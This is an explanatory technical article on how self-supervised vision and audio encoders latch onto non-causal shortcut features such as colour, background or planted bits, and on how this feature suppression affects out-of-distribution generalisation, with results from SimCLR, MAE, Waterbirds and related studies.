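# Non-causal shortcut factors in self-supervised learning and their effect on out-of-distribution generalisation

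## What does a self-supervised model learn from, and what is a non-causal factor?

Self-supervised learning (SSL) trains a neural network on data without human labels. The training task comes from the data itself. For example, the network may have to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph, or fill in the hidden parts of an image. The task is only a means of training the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a vector of numbers called a representation. Engineers keep the encoder and use its representations for other tasks, such as telling bird species apart.

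Self-supervised learning works well. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a simple classifier on top of a self-supervised encoder reaches 89.8% accuracy on iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, against 87.0% for the best encoder trained on weak labels such as captions. But a network can often solve the training task partly with attributes that are irrelevant to the later task, such as the colour of a photograph, the style of a drawing, the background, or the laboratory batch of a microscope slide. If the representation relies on such an attribute, accuracy may be high on familiar data but fall when the attribute changes. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether training with labels would avoid it.

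### Learning by matching views

Contrastive learning is SSL in which the network must pick out a matching item from many others. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard example, SimCLR. It makes two randomly altered copies, called views, of each image in a batch by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and one of them serves as the anchor. The views of all the other images in the batch are negatives, so a batch of 8,192 images supplies 16,382 negatives for every positive pair. The encoder turns each view into a vector, and a small extra network, discarded after training, transforms that vector again. Training adjusts both networks so that the anchor's final vector lies close to its partner's and far from those of the negatives.

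The usual loss for this purpose is InfoNCE, which goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). With one positive and $m$ negatives for each anchor, the set-up that Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, use, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{\exp(q_+/\tau)}{\exp(q_+/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp(q_i/\tau)}\right]$$

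Here $x$ is the anchor, $x^+$ the positive and $x_1^-,\dots,x_m^-$ the $m$ negatives. The encoder $f$ outputs vectors of length 1, so the similarity of anchor and positive, $q_+=f(x)\cdot f(x^+)$, is the cosine of the angle between their representations. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Likewise, $q_i=f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)$ is the cosine for the anchor and the $i$-th negative. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that divides every similarity before the exponential. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the positive being the one candidate, out of $m+1$, that comes from the same image as the anchor. Its negative logarithm is a penalty that is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of images and alterations.

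To see the effect of the temperature $\tau$, suppose the positive has similarity 0.9 to the anchor and three negatives each have similarity 0.1. With $\tau=0.5$, the fraction is about 0.62 and the loss is 0.47, so training can still reduce the loss considerably by pushing the negatives further from the anchor. With $\tau=0.1$, the fraction is 0.999 and the loss is close to zero, so only negatives that closely resemble the anchor would add much to it.

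The negatives are meant to prevent what *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) calls representation collapse. If training only pulled positives together, an encoder could minimise the loss by giving every input the same vector. Some later methods prevent collapse without negatives.

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* shows that the optimal score for a candidate is proportional to the ratio of its probability given the anchor to its overall probability. The formula does not refer to objects, so any attribute that the two views share and most negatives lack raises this ratio, whether it is the shape of a dog or the orange evening light in the photograph. Once the encoder can identify the positive from an easy attribute, encoding a harder one reduces the loss little further. The resulting omission is called feature suppression. Robinson and colleagues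 say that an encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its outputs is the same whatever value the feature takes. A classifier built on such a representation could not recover the feature, however many labels it had.

### Learning by filling in

Reconstruction-based learning asks for the input itself. In the masked autoencoder (MAE) of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, the training procedure cuts an image into square patches and hides a random 75% of them. Of 196 patches, 49 remain. The encoder processes only these. A second, smaller network, the decoder, then receives the encoded patches together with placeholders that mark where the missing ones belong, and it predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error over the set $M$ of hidden patches:

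$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert \hat{x}_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ holds the true pixel values of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the predicted ones (dividing by the number of pixels in a patch changes only the scale). Visible patches do not count. After training, the decoder goes and the encoder stays.

The method hides so much of the image because neighbouring patches resemble each other. If only a few were missing, a network could fill the gaps by continuing lines and textures, without learning what is in the scene. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, classification accuracy using the learned representation rose steadily with the share of hidden patches, from 54.6% to 73.5% at the best setting.

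The squared error weights all hidden pixels equally, so a patch of foliage behind a bird counts as much as a patch of its beak. The model is therefore trained to reconstruct the foliage, whereas a contrastive model could use it as one of several clues.

### Reading the representation with a linear probe

Both kinds of training produce vectors that people can't interpret directly, so researchers commonly use a linear probe to find out what the vectors contain. They freeze the encoder, compute vectors for a set of labelled images, and train a classifier that uses only weighted sums of each vector's entries. If the probe does well, the vectors contain the information needed to predict the labels, and it is easy to extract. Chen and colleagues reported 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet for their best SimCLR encoder, which matched a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained with labels from the start.

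A poor linear-probe result is harder to interpret. The large MAE encoder that scored 73.5% under a linear probe reached 84.9% when He and colleagues fine-tuned it, adjusting the encoder's own weights using the labels. The encoder had evidently already captured, or nearly captured, some of the information the classifier needed, but in a form that weighted sums could not use. The probe can also pick up accidental correlations from its own labelled training set. If nearly all the ducks in that set are on ponds, the probe can learn to rely on pond features even when the encoder represents ducks and ponds equally well.

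### Nuisance is relative to a task

A nuisance factor is an attribute of the input that does not determine the answer to the task at hand, so the same attribute can be a nuisance for one task but not for another. Colour is a nuisance when the task is to read a handwritten digit, since a red 3 and a green 3 are both threes, but it determines the answer when the task is to judge whether a tomato is ripe. SSL happens before anyone has chosen a task, and no term in the InfoNCE or MAE loss depends on that choice.

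Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, argue that any attribute could matter for some later task, even watermarks, if the task is to detect them. They therefore define a shortcut by the training task alone, as a feature that is easy to learn, predicts the right answer, and lets the network stop learning once it has found it. A shortcut in this sense may be useful later. A non-causal shortcut factor is narrower. It is a nuisance factor that the model uses to match or reconstruct pairs. Whether an encoder relies on one therefore depends on both the encoder and the task, and removing colour from the representation will help with the digits but hurt performance on the tomatoes.

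The problem dates from the start of modern SSL. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to predict which of eight neighbouring positions one image patch occupied relative to another. They left a gap between the patches and shifted them randomly by a few pixels, so that the network could not simply match lines that continued from one patch to the other. The network used chromatic aberration instead. Many camera lenses shrink one colour channel, usually green, towards the centre of the image, and the resulting colour fringes reveal where a patch was relative to the lens. Doersch and colleagues noticed this because some patches that the network treated as similar came from the same position in different images and had nothing else in common. They countered it by discarding part of the colour information.

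Networks trained to predict how far an image has been rotated often relied on watermarks, whose lettering shows which way is up. To measure how much harm a shortcut can do, Minderer and colleagues drew a small arrow into every image of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Probe accuracy fell from 81.8% to 17.8%. Shortcuts can also come from outside the image. In SimCLR, both views of a pair sat on the same processor, and certain batch statistics computed there revealed which views matched, so its designers had to change how the processors shared those statistics.

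### Environments, and why the factor is "non-causal"

Arrows and watermarks harm the representation outright, while a background or a style can do subtler damage that appears only when the data change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) supplies the usual vocabulary for this. An environment is a setting in which somebody collects data, such as a place, a period, a hospital or a measuring device. The paper's running example is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographed cows stand on green pasture, perhaps 80% of them in one country and 90% in another, and a network that has learned to recognise cows by the green background fails on a cow at the beach. The relation between pasture and cow varies across environments, but the animal's shape identifies it in all of them.

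Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accuracy on data from environments that differ from the training ones. Arjovsky and colleagues make it strict by taking the worst case,

$$\text{worst-case error of }f=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\,\mathrm{err}_e(f)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_e(f)$ is the average error that predictor $f$ makes in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}$ contains every environment that might occur, including many that the training data do not cover.

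They also give a three-variable example that explains the word "non-causal". A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ differs between environments. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Ordinary least squares with both inputs gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. At $\sigma^2=10$ these weights are 0.09 and 0.91; at $\sigma^2=20$ they are 0.05 and 0.95. The regression relies almost entirely on $X_2$, the effect of $Y$, because it is the less noisy predictor within these environments. If a new environment sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, the prediction jumps to over 900,000 while $Y$ does not change. Minimising the training error produces this fragile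 predictor, and more data from the same environments would not change that.

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, carry this way of thinking over to SSL. They treat both families as learning from pairs. In contrastive learning the pair consists of two views, one of them the anchor. In masked reconstruction it consists of the partly hidden image and the original, and the original is the anchor. In either case the anchor plays the part that a label plays in ordinary training: it is the target towards which training moves the other member of the pair. They then write that other member as

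$$x^+=F(s,\,x^{\text{anchor}})+\epsilon$$

The function $F$ is fixed and invertible, and it makes an image from two inputs, the anchor and $s$. The term $\epsilon$ is independent noise. The anchor supplies the content, while $s$ is an unobserved variable that covers everything else about how the image looks, such as its colour, texture, background or style. We assume $s$ contains no information that the task needs. If the anchor is a handwritten 3 and $s$ is "red", then $x^+$ is a red 3.

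The process that generates the images is the same in all environments, but the link between $s$ and the anchor varies. Qiang and colleagues draw this link as a dotted line because it has no fixed form. In one collection of digits, the colour may depend on the class, so that high digits are mostly red; in another, the dependence may be reversed. In a collection of pictures from several sources, the style may vary with the batch and have little to do with the class. An encoder that uses $s$ to decide whether two images match has learned a relation that held in its training data but may not hold elsewhere. Qiang and colleagues build a causal theory of SSL's failures on this observation.

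The assumption about the task, not the equation, determines which attributes belong to $s$. For the tomatoes, colour would have to be grouped with the anchor instead.

### Test sets with a known nuisance factor

Measuring a model's reliance on $s$ requires data in which $s$ is controlled. ColoredMNIST, also from Arjovsky and colleagues, does this with handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, but 25% of the labels are flipped at random, so even a model that recognises every shape correctly matches the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is then coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% of cases in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does during training, but usually points to the wrong label at test. A network trained with ordinary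 supervised learning scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same kind of network scored 73.0% on the test environment when the digits were grey.

PACS changes the nuisance factor, style, more naturally. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, assembled 9,991 pictures of seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) in four styles. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. Earlier benchmarks consisted of photographs that differed in camera or composition, and deep networks already handled those fairly well. Sketches are harder, and scarce enough that a model trained on other images might have to recognise them. The usual protocol, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes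 it, trains on three styles and tests on the fourth. Style does not have to predict the class. The test measures whether a model can still recognise the classes in a style that was missing from the labelled training data, though an encoder pretrained on images from the web has probably already processed sketches.

The choice of measure matters most for the Waterbirds dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, while in the test set each kind appears equally often on both. Bird type and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy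 among them.

The table below combines group sizes from *ExMap* (2024) with accuracies, in per cent, from *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025). The 2025 paper tested one trained classifier on 1,000 of the test images in three ways: with its usual input, with only the foreground visible, and with only the background visible. The last row is a recalculated average that weights the four groups by their share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do.

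| Group | Training images | Test images | Usual input | Foreground only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 97.6 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 70.5 | 78.1 | 30.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 77.0 | 84.1 | 34.5 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 98.2 | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Average over the tested images | | | 84.7 | 84.1 | 61.3 |
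| Average with training-set weights | | | 96.5 | 88.4 | 89.1 |

With training-set weights the classifier appears to be 96.5% accurate, yet it misjudges three in ten landbirds on water. The two mismatched groups make up 5% of the training set, so even total failure on them could cost no more than five points of that average. The other columns are stranger still. Judged by the same average, the classifier does slightly better with the bird hidden than with the background hidden. Worst-group accuracy reverses the order, 30.3% against 78.1%. (The masks that separated foreground from background came from the classifier's own preprocessing, so bits of bird may have stayed in the background images.)

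Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups somebody thought to define. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species inside a minority group of Waterbirds, most existing methods lost a notable part of their worst-group accuracy, although the four groups were defined the same way. The paper also uses a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so the original has some birds in the wrong class.

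Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds has improved a great deal since 2019, when Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with labels and obtained 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) trained linear probes on frozen encoders from DINOv2, a family of self-supervised models. The smallest encoder gave 88.7% on average and 72.7% in the worst group, and the largest gave 97.8% and 92.8%. The largest encoder's average is within a point of the ResNet-50's, although the two papers may weight their averages differently, but its worst-group accuracy is almost 33 points higher.

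## How can a contrastive model match pairs by colour instead of by object?

Two random crops of one photograph can show different things. In a picture of a red bus on a grey street, one crop may contain a headlamp and the other a rear window. But both crops have similar reds and greys in similar proportions, and most crops of other photographs do not. A contrastive model can therefore match the two crops by comparing colour histograms, which count how many pixels have each intensity, without learning what a bus looks like.

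### What happens without colour distortion

"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" (SimCLR) proposed this explanation in 2020. It compared encoders trained with only one or two kinds of alteration, testing each with a linear probe on ImageNet. Random cropping alone gave an accuracy of 33.1% and colour distortion alone 18.8%, but the two together gave about 56%. (Only one view of each pair was altered, which lowers the scores.) With a single alteration, the networks could identify the positive almost perfectly and still had poor representations. Histograms of pixel intensity suggested a reason, as they were nearly the same for different crops of one image but differed between images.

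With both views altered as usual, the contrastive model's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2% as colour distortion increased from an eighth of its default strength to full strength. The same increase lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. If colour distortion helped mainly by making the training set more varied, the network trained with labels should have improved too.

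Colour distortion combines jitter, which randomly shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, with converting some views to grey. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) separates the two. The paper introduced BYOL, a method that pulls positive pairs together without negatives, and compared it with a reproduction of SimCLR. The table gives ImageNet accuracies in per cent.

| Alteration removed | SimCLR | BYOL |
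|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 72.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 67.3 | 71.9 |
| Blur | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Colour jitter | 63.7 | 71.8 |
| Conversion to grey | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| Colour jitter and conversion to grey | 45.7 | 63.4 |

Removing one colour alteration lowered SimCLR's score by 4 to 6 points. Removing both lowered it by 22, far more than the two separate losses combined, which would be expected if either alteration alone makes the colour histogram an unreliable cue. BYOL lost 9 points when both were removed. It has no negatives to tell apart, so it may rely less on cues that separate images.

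These accuracies show that an encoder trained on intact colours learns less about objects. They do not show that it matches histograms instead.

### How few bits are enough

A short calculation shows how much of the training task a simple attribute can solve. Suppose each anchor has one positive and 511 negatives, and the encoder keeps only one attribute, which both views share and which takes $2^k$ equally likely values. Such an attribute carries $k$ bits. At a low temperature, a negative with a different value adds almost nothing to the loss. A negative with the same value has exactly the same representation as the positive, so the model can only guess between them. On average $511/2^k$ negatives share the anchor's value, which gives

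$$\mathcal{L}(k)\approx\ln\left(1+\frac{511}{2^k}\right)$$

| Bits $k$ | Possible values | Negatives that share the anchor's value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 511 | 6.24 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 2.83 |
| 9 | 512 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Measuring the average red, green and blue of a crop on eight levels each gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations, or nine bits of information. An encoder that kept only these nine bits would remove 89% of the loss. In real photographs the three averages are correlated and carry fewer bits, but a full colour histogram contains many more than three numbers.

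Little pressure is left to learn the object, and it comes from only some of the anchors. With nine bits, about 37% of anchors have no lookalike among their negatives, and training can gain almost nothing from them. With twelve bits, the share is 88%. (Because the number of lookalikes varies, the true average loss is a little below the formula's value: 0.57 instead of 0.69 at nine bits.)

The object's class is just another attribute in this calculation. With 1,000 equally frequent classes, it carries about ten bits, and an encoder that kept only the class would have a loss of about $\ln(1+511/1000)=0.41$. The class is also much harder to compute than an average colour.

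### Planting an easy feature in the images

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested this kind of competition directly by building images whose features they controlled.

One dataset overlays a handwritten MNIST digit on each ImageNet photograph, in nine fixed places, and varies how many different digit images are used. The more digit images there are, the fewer negatives share the anchor's digit, until the digit almost identifies the photograph. As the number of digit images grew, a linear probe on SimCLR's representation became better at reading the digits and much worse at recognising the photographed objects. Batch size and the depth of the extra network after the encoder made a negligible difference. A ResNet-50 trained with the ImageNet labels was about as accurate however many digit images there were, so the digits were not simply hiding the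 objects.

In another dataset, Chen, Luo and Li added meaningless random bits instead of digits. They gave each image extra channels besides red, green and blue. Each extra channel had the same value, 0 or 1, at every pixel, and together the channels encoded a random integer. SimCLR's alterations changed only the ordinary channels, so the bits were identical in both views. On MNIST, a few bits were enough to make the probe's accuracy drop quickly. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits reduced it to the level of an encoder whose output does not depend on the picture, and ImageNet gave similar results. Other contrastive losses, other batch sizes and a stored queue of extra negatives did not prevent the drop, and preliminary runs with BYOL showed suppression as well. The same bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input.

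Larger batches help only slowly, because each extra bit in the attribute halves the number of lookalikes, and the batch has to double to restore it. In the formula above, raising the number of negatives from 511 to the 16,382 of SimCLR's largest batches lifts the loss of a nine-bit encoder from 0.69 to 3.50, but a 14-bit attribute brings it back to 0.69. Chen, Luo and Li calculate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, which is more than most datasets contain.

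They also tested a more natural competition, between a large object and a small one. They placed two digits on a canvas of 112 × 112 pixels, kept one at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the other. The table shows a linear probe's accuracy, in per cent, in then recognising the small digit on its own.

| Encoder | Other digit 20 px | 40 px | 50 px | 60 px | 80 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
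| SimCLR, $\tau=0.05$ | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, $\tau=0.2$ | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

The probe classified the large digit with at least 97.7% accuracy in every SimCLR run. But at the higher temperature, when the large digit was three times as wide as the small one, the probe classified the small digit hardly better from SimCLR's features than from those of an untrained network. Having several objects in one image does not by itself cause this failure, because SimCLR still reached about 99% accuracy with eight digits of equal size.

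Both the method and the data affect how severe the suppression is. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, stacked a CIFAR-10 picture and an MNIST digit as separate channels of one image and trained two contrastive methods on these combined images. SimCLR's representation gave 99% accuracy on the digits and 10% on the pictures, which is chance for ten classes. MoCo-v2, which compares each anchor with a stored queue of negatives, gave 98% on the digits and 77% on the pictures. The larger number of negatives may explain part of the difference, although the queue did not help in the random-bit experiment.

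Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that all of these images are artificial. In a real photograph, nobody can set the number of bits in the background while holding everything else fixed. The experiments show that an easy shared feature can keep a model from learning a harder one, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary data.

### The loss does not require the object

Robinson and colleagues prove that an encoder can reach the minimum of the loss without learning the features that the encoders in these experiments missed. Longer training or better optimisation would therefore not guarantee that an encoder learns them.

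Alongside suppression, in which a feature's value leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, they define its opposite: an encoder distinguishes a feature if different values lead to outputs that never overlap. Many encoders do neither. Robinson and colleagues then let the number of negatives grow without limit, which turns the InfoNCE loss, apart from a constant, into a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}$$

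The first term, alignment, is zero when both views of an image always receive the same vector. The second, uniformity, is smallest when the vectors of all images are spread evenly over the unit sphere.

Suppose an image has several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension. An encoder that outputs only colour has perfect alignment, because both views have the same colour, and perfect uniformity, because colour is evenly spread. It therefore reaches the lowest possible loss. An encoder that outputs only shape does too, for the same reasons. Proposition 1 states this result: an encoder can reach the lowest loss whether it suppresses shape or distinguishes it. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) uses the same reasoning to attribute the problem to the uniformity term, which any evenly spread feature satisfies.

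The proof depends on an idealised feature that varies continuously over a whole sphere and so can separate an anchor from any number of negatives. If the feature were a colour with only ten values, the encoder would have just ten different outputs, too few to do this, and would score badly on uniformity. Real shortcuts, like the nine-bit attribute above, bring the loss close to its minimum without reaching it. Proposition 1 therefore shows that an encoder can reach the minimum loss while suppressing features, but it cannot be used to predict which features an actual encoder will drop.

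Researchers also disagree about how much an encoder must lose before the word applies. On Trifeature, a set of images that each have one of ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, Zhang and colleagues found that a probe on SimCLR's representation reached 100% for colour, 92% for texture and 44% for shape. An accuracy of 44% is far above chance, so the encoder does not suppress shape in Robinson and colleagues' sense. It does in the sense of Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*. They describe each feature of interest as a numerical function $h_j$ of the input $X$ with average zero, and measure how well the best weighted sum of the representation's entries predicts it:

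$$e_j(f)=\inf_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_j(X)-a^\top\big(f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

An encoder suppresses a set of features if this error is above zero for any of them. This definition fits what a linear probe measures, so a feature counts as suppressed if it is present but a linear classifier cannot fully recover it, even if a more flexible classifier could. Most of the experiments in this section use linear probes, so their low scores do not show whether a feature is missing or only hard to recover linearly.

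### A lower loss can mean a worse representation

If an encoder can lower its loss by using colour more thoroughly, the loss is a poor guide to how well it represents anything else. Robinson and colleagues checked this with 33 SimCLR encoders trained on Trifeature with different settings. Encoders with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with digits printed over them, those with a lower loss likewise tended to make fewer errors on the digits and more on the photographed objects. Because the second sample is small and the settings differed between encoders, the correlations alone do not prove that the easy features, colour and digits, caused the errors on the other features.

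SimCLR's results also show that a network can be better at finding the positive but score lower under a linear probe. In one comparison, networks whose output vectors could have any length found the positive 92% of the time and scored 57% under a linear probe. With unit-length vectors and a temperature of 0.1, the network found the positive 88% of the time and scored 64.4%.

The temperature $\tau$ and the share of hard negatives both affect which features an encoder represents well. Hard negatives are negative images that the encoder already places close to the anchor. At high temperatures and with ordinary negatives, Robinson and colleagues' encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. At low temperatures or with hard negatives, the pattern reversed. Colour was the easy feature, since a probe could read it quite accurately even from an untrained network.

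The nine-bit example shows why temperature has this effect. Suppose that images with different representations have a similarity of 0. At $\tau=0.1$, an encoder that keeps only the nine bits has a loss of 0.70, and one that tells all the images apart has a loss of 0.02, so learning more than colour lowers the loss by 0.68. At $\tau=0.5$, the two losses are 4.26 and 4.25, a difference of only 0.01, because the 510 or so dissimilar negatives contribute so much to the loss that the one lookalike barely changes it.

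A very strong focus on lookalikes causes the opposite problem, which Robinson and colleagues explain with their Proposition 2. Suppose that the anchor, the positive and all the negatives always have the same colour, though the colour varies from batch to batch. Colour is then useless for finding the positive. To minimise the loss, the encoder must spread the images of each colour over the entire sphere. Its outputs then have the same distribution for every colour, which is the definition of suppression. Neither setting let the encoders represent all three features well at once, so Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification, which perturbs the representations during training.

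### Why training settles on the easy feature

If several encoders reach the same loss, something other than the loss must decide between them. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, attribute the choice to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights) to end at simple solutions. They make this precise for a linear encoder $f(x)=Wx+b$ with $p$ outputs and images of the form

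$$x=y\,\phi_1v_1+y_{\text{sub}}\,\phi_2v_2+\rho_k\,\phi_kv_k+\text{noise}$$

The vectors $v_1,v_2,\dots$ are perpendicular directions, one for each feature, and $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ are the strengths of the features. The signs $y$, $y_{\text{sub}}$ and $\rho_k$ are each 1 or −1. In their example, $y$ encodes whether the animal is a dog or a cat, $y_{\text{sub}}$ whether it is fluffy, and $\rho_k$ whether the background is grass or forest. Each image has only one of the $K-2$ background features, so a background feature has variance $\phi_k^2/(K-2)$ over the whole dataset. They replace InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyse and has squares where InfoNCE has exponentials.

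Their first theorem concerns encoders with too few outputs. The relevant values are the variances of all $K$ features and the number 1, which stands for the constant term $b$. If the variance of the class feature is not among the $p$ largest of these values, then with high probability the solution with the smallest weights ignores the class completely. Other solutions keep the class and reach the same minimum, but their weights are larger.

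In an example with $K=4$, the dog-or-cat class has variance 0.64, fluffiness has 1, and the two backgrounds have 0.9 and 0.7. The list in descending order is 1, 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.64. An encoder with four outputs learns fluffiness and both backgrounds but can't distinguish dogs from cats. If the weaker background's variance falls to 0.5, the class moves up to fourth place and the encoder learns it. An encoder with five outputs learns all four factors.

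Xue and colleagues then trained deep networks on images with random bits added. With one bit added to CIFAR-100 images, accuracy on the 100 categories was 11.7% for a very narrow ResNet-18, and 34.1% and 38.5% for wider ones. The wider networks had larger representations, which should help according to the theorem, but they may also have been better networks in general, so these figures do not isolate the effect of representation size.

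A second theorem gives conditions under which the solution with the smallest weights does not use the class feature, however large the representation is. It assumes that there are so many possible background features that almost every image has its own, and that alterations leave the background intact but slightly disturb the class feature. SimCLR without colour distortion is in a similar situation, because a photograph's colour histogram is nearly unique and survives cropping, whereas a crop can remove the dog's head. The theorem also matches Xue and colleagues' results on MNIST with 15 random bits, where a larger representation did not help.

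The theorems concern the solution with the smallest weights, and Xue and colleagues say it is unsettled whether gradient descent finds that solution in problems of this type. In their simulations of the linear model, the encoder relied less on the class feature once a background feature had the larger variance, as predicted.

Training with labels can discard features too. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 contrastively on CIFAR-100, treating all images of the same broad class as matches. Its accuracy on the finer categories rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then fell. Adding the ordinary contrastive loss, in which only views of the same image match, raised the final accuracy on the finer categories from 26.1% to 41.4%. Conversely, on MNIST with random bits, adding labels to ordinary contrastive training raised digit accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%.

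*Whence the Voice?* (2026) finds the same bias in networks that learn to locate sounds in video by matching sound to image. When two things make a noise at once, the sound-image pair that starts with the higher similarity dominates training. A thresholding step then increases this advantage until the other source contributes almost nothing.

### Suppression in ordinary training data

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) studies a model that matches audio clips to written captions with a contrastive loss, using speech recordings with no deliberately planted shortcut. The model needs captions, so it is not purely self-supervised, but its negatives play the same role as in SimCLR. After Tonmoy added a large quantity of spoken words to the training data, the model's accuracy at recognising keywords rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, while its accuracy at recognising the speaker's emotion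 fell from 34.8% to 21.1%.

To improve emotion accuracy, Tonmoy collected 29,428 clips whose captions all named an emotion or a sound such as laughter, and continued training on them. Accuracy did not change. Training on only 7,442 clips, in which 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences in different moods, raised emotion accuracy to 50.8% but lowered the keyword score by about five points.

The difference depends on what distinguishes a clip from its negatives. A caption about a man yelling near some ducks describes an emotion, but the model can find the match from the ducks alone. When everybody speaks the same twelve sentences, the words no longer identify the clip, so the model has to use tone of voice. To test this explanation, Tonmoy kept the audio of the larger collection and replaced its varied captions with a few that differed only in emotion. Emotion accuracy rose by 8.9 points,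 averaged over three runs. Grouping clips from similar scenes into the same batch had no effect on its own. The replacement captions are close to emotion labels, so some of the gain may come from cleaner supervision.

A contrastive model can miss an attribute for reasons other than suppression. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, on pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as whether a rabbit faces left or right. CLIP averaged 20% over nine kinds of difference, which they count as feature suppression. However, few captions mention which way a rabbit is facing. An attribute that appears in an image but not in its caption cannot help the model match the two, whether or not an easier feature competes with it.

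### Does the shortcut survive with more data?

The early experiments used about a million images or fewer, and more data may change the outcome. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. In this account, a network adopts a complex feature only when the feature shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the feature's own description. That reduction grows with the number of examples while the feature's description stays the same length, so networks should move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the dataset grows. In the nine-bit example, a leftover loss of 0.57 per anchor is small for one image but adds up over 100 million. The paper analyses only supervised learning, so extending its argument to contrastive training is a conjecture.

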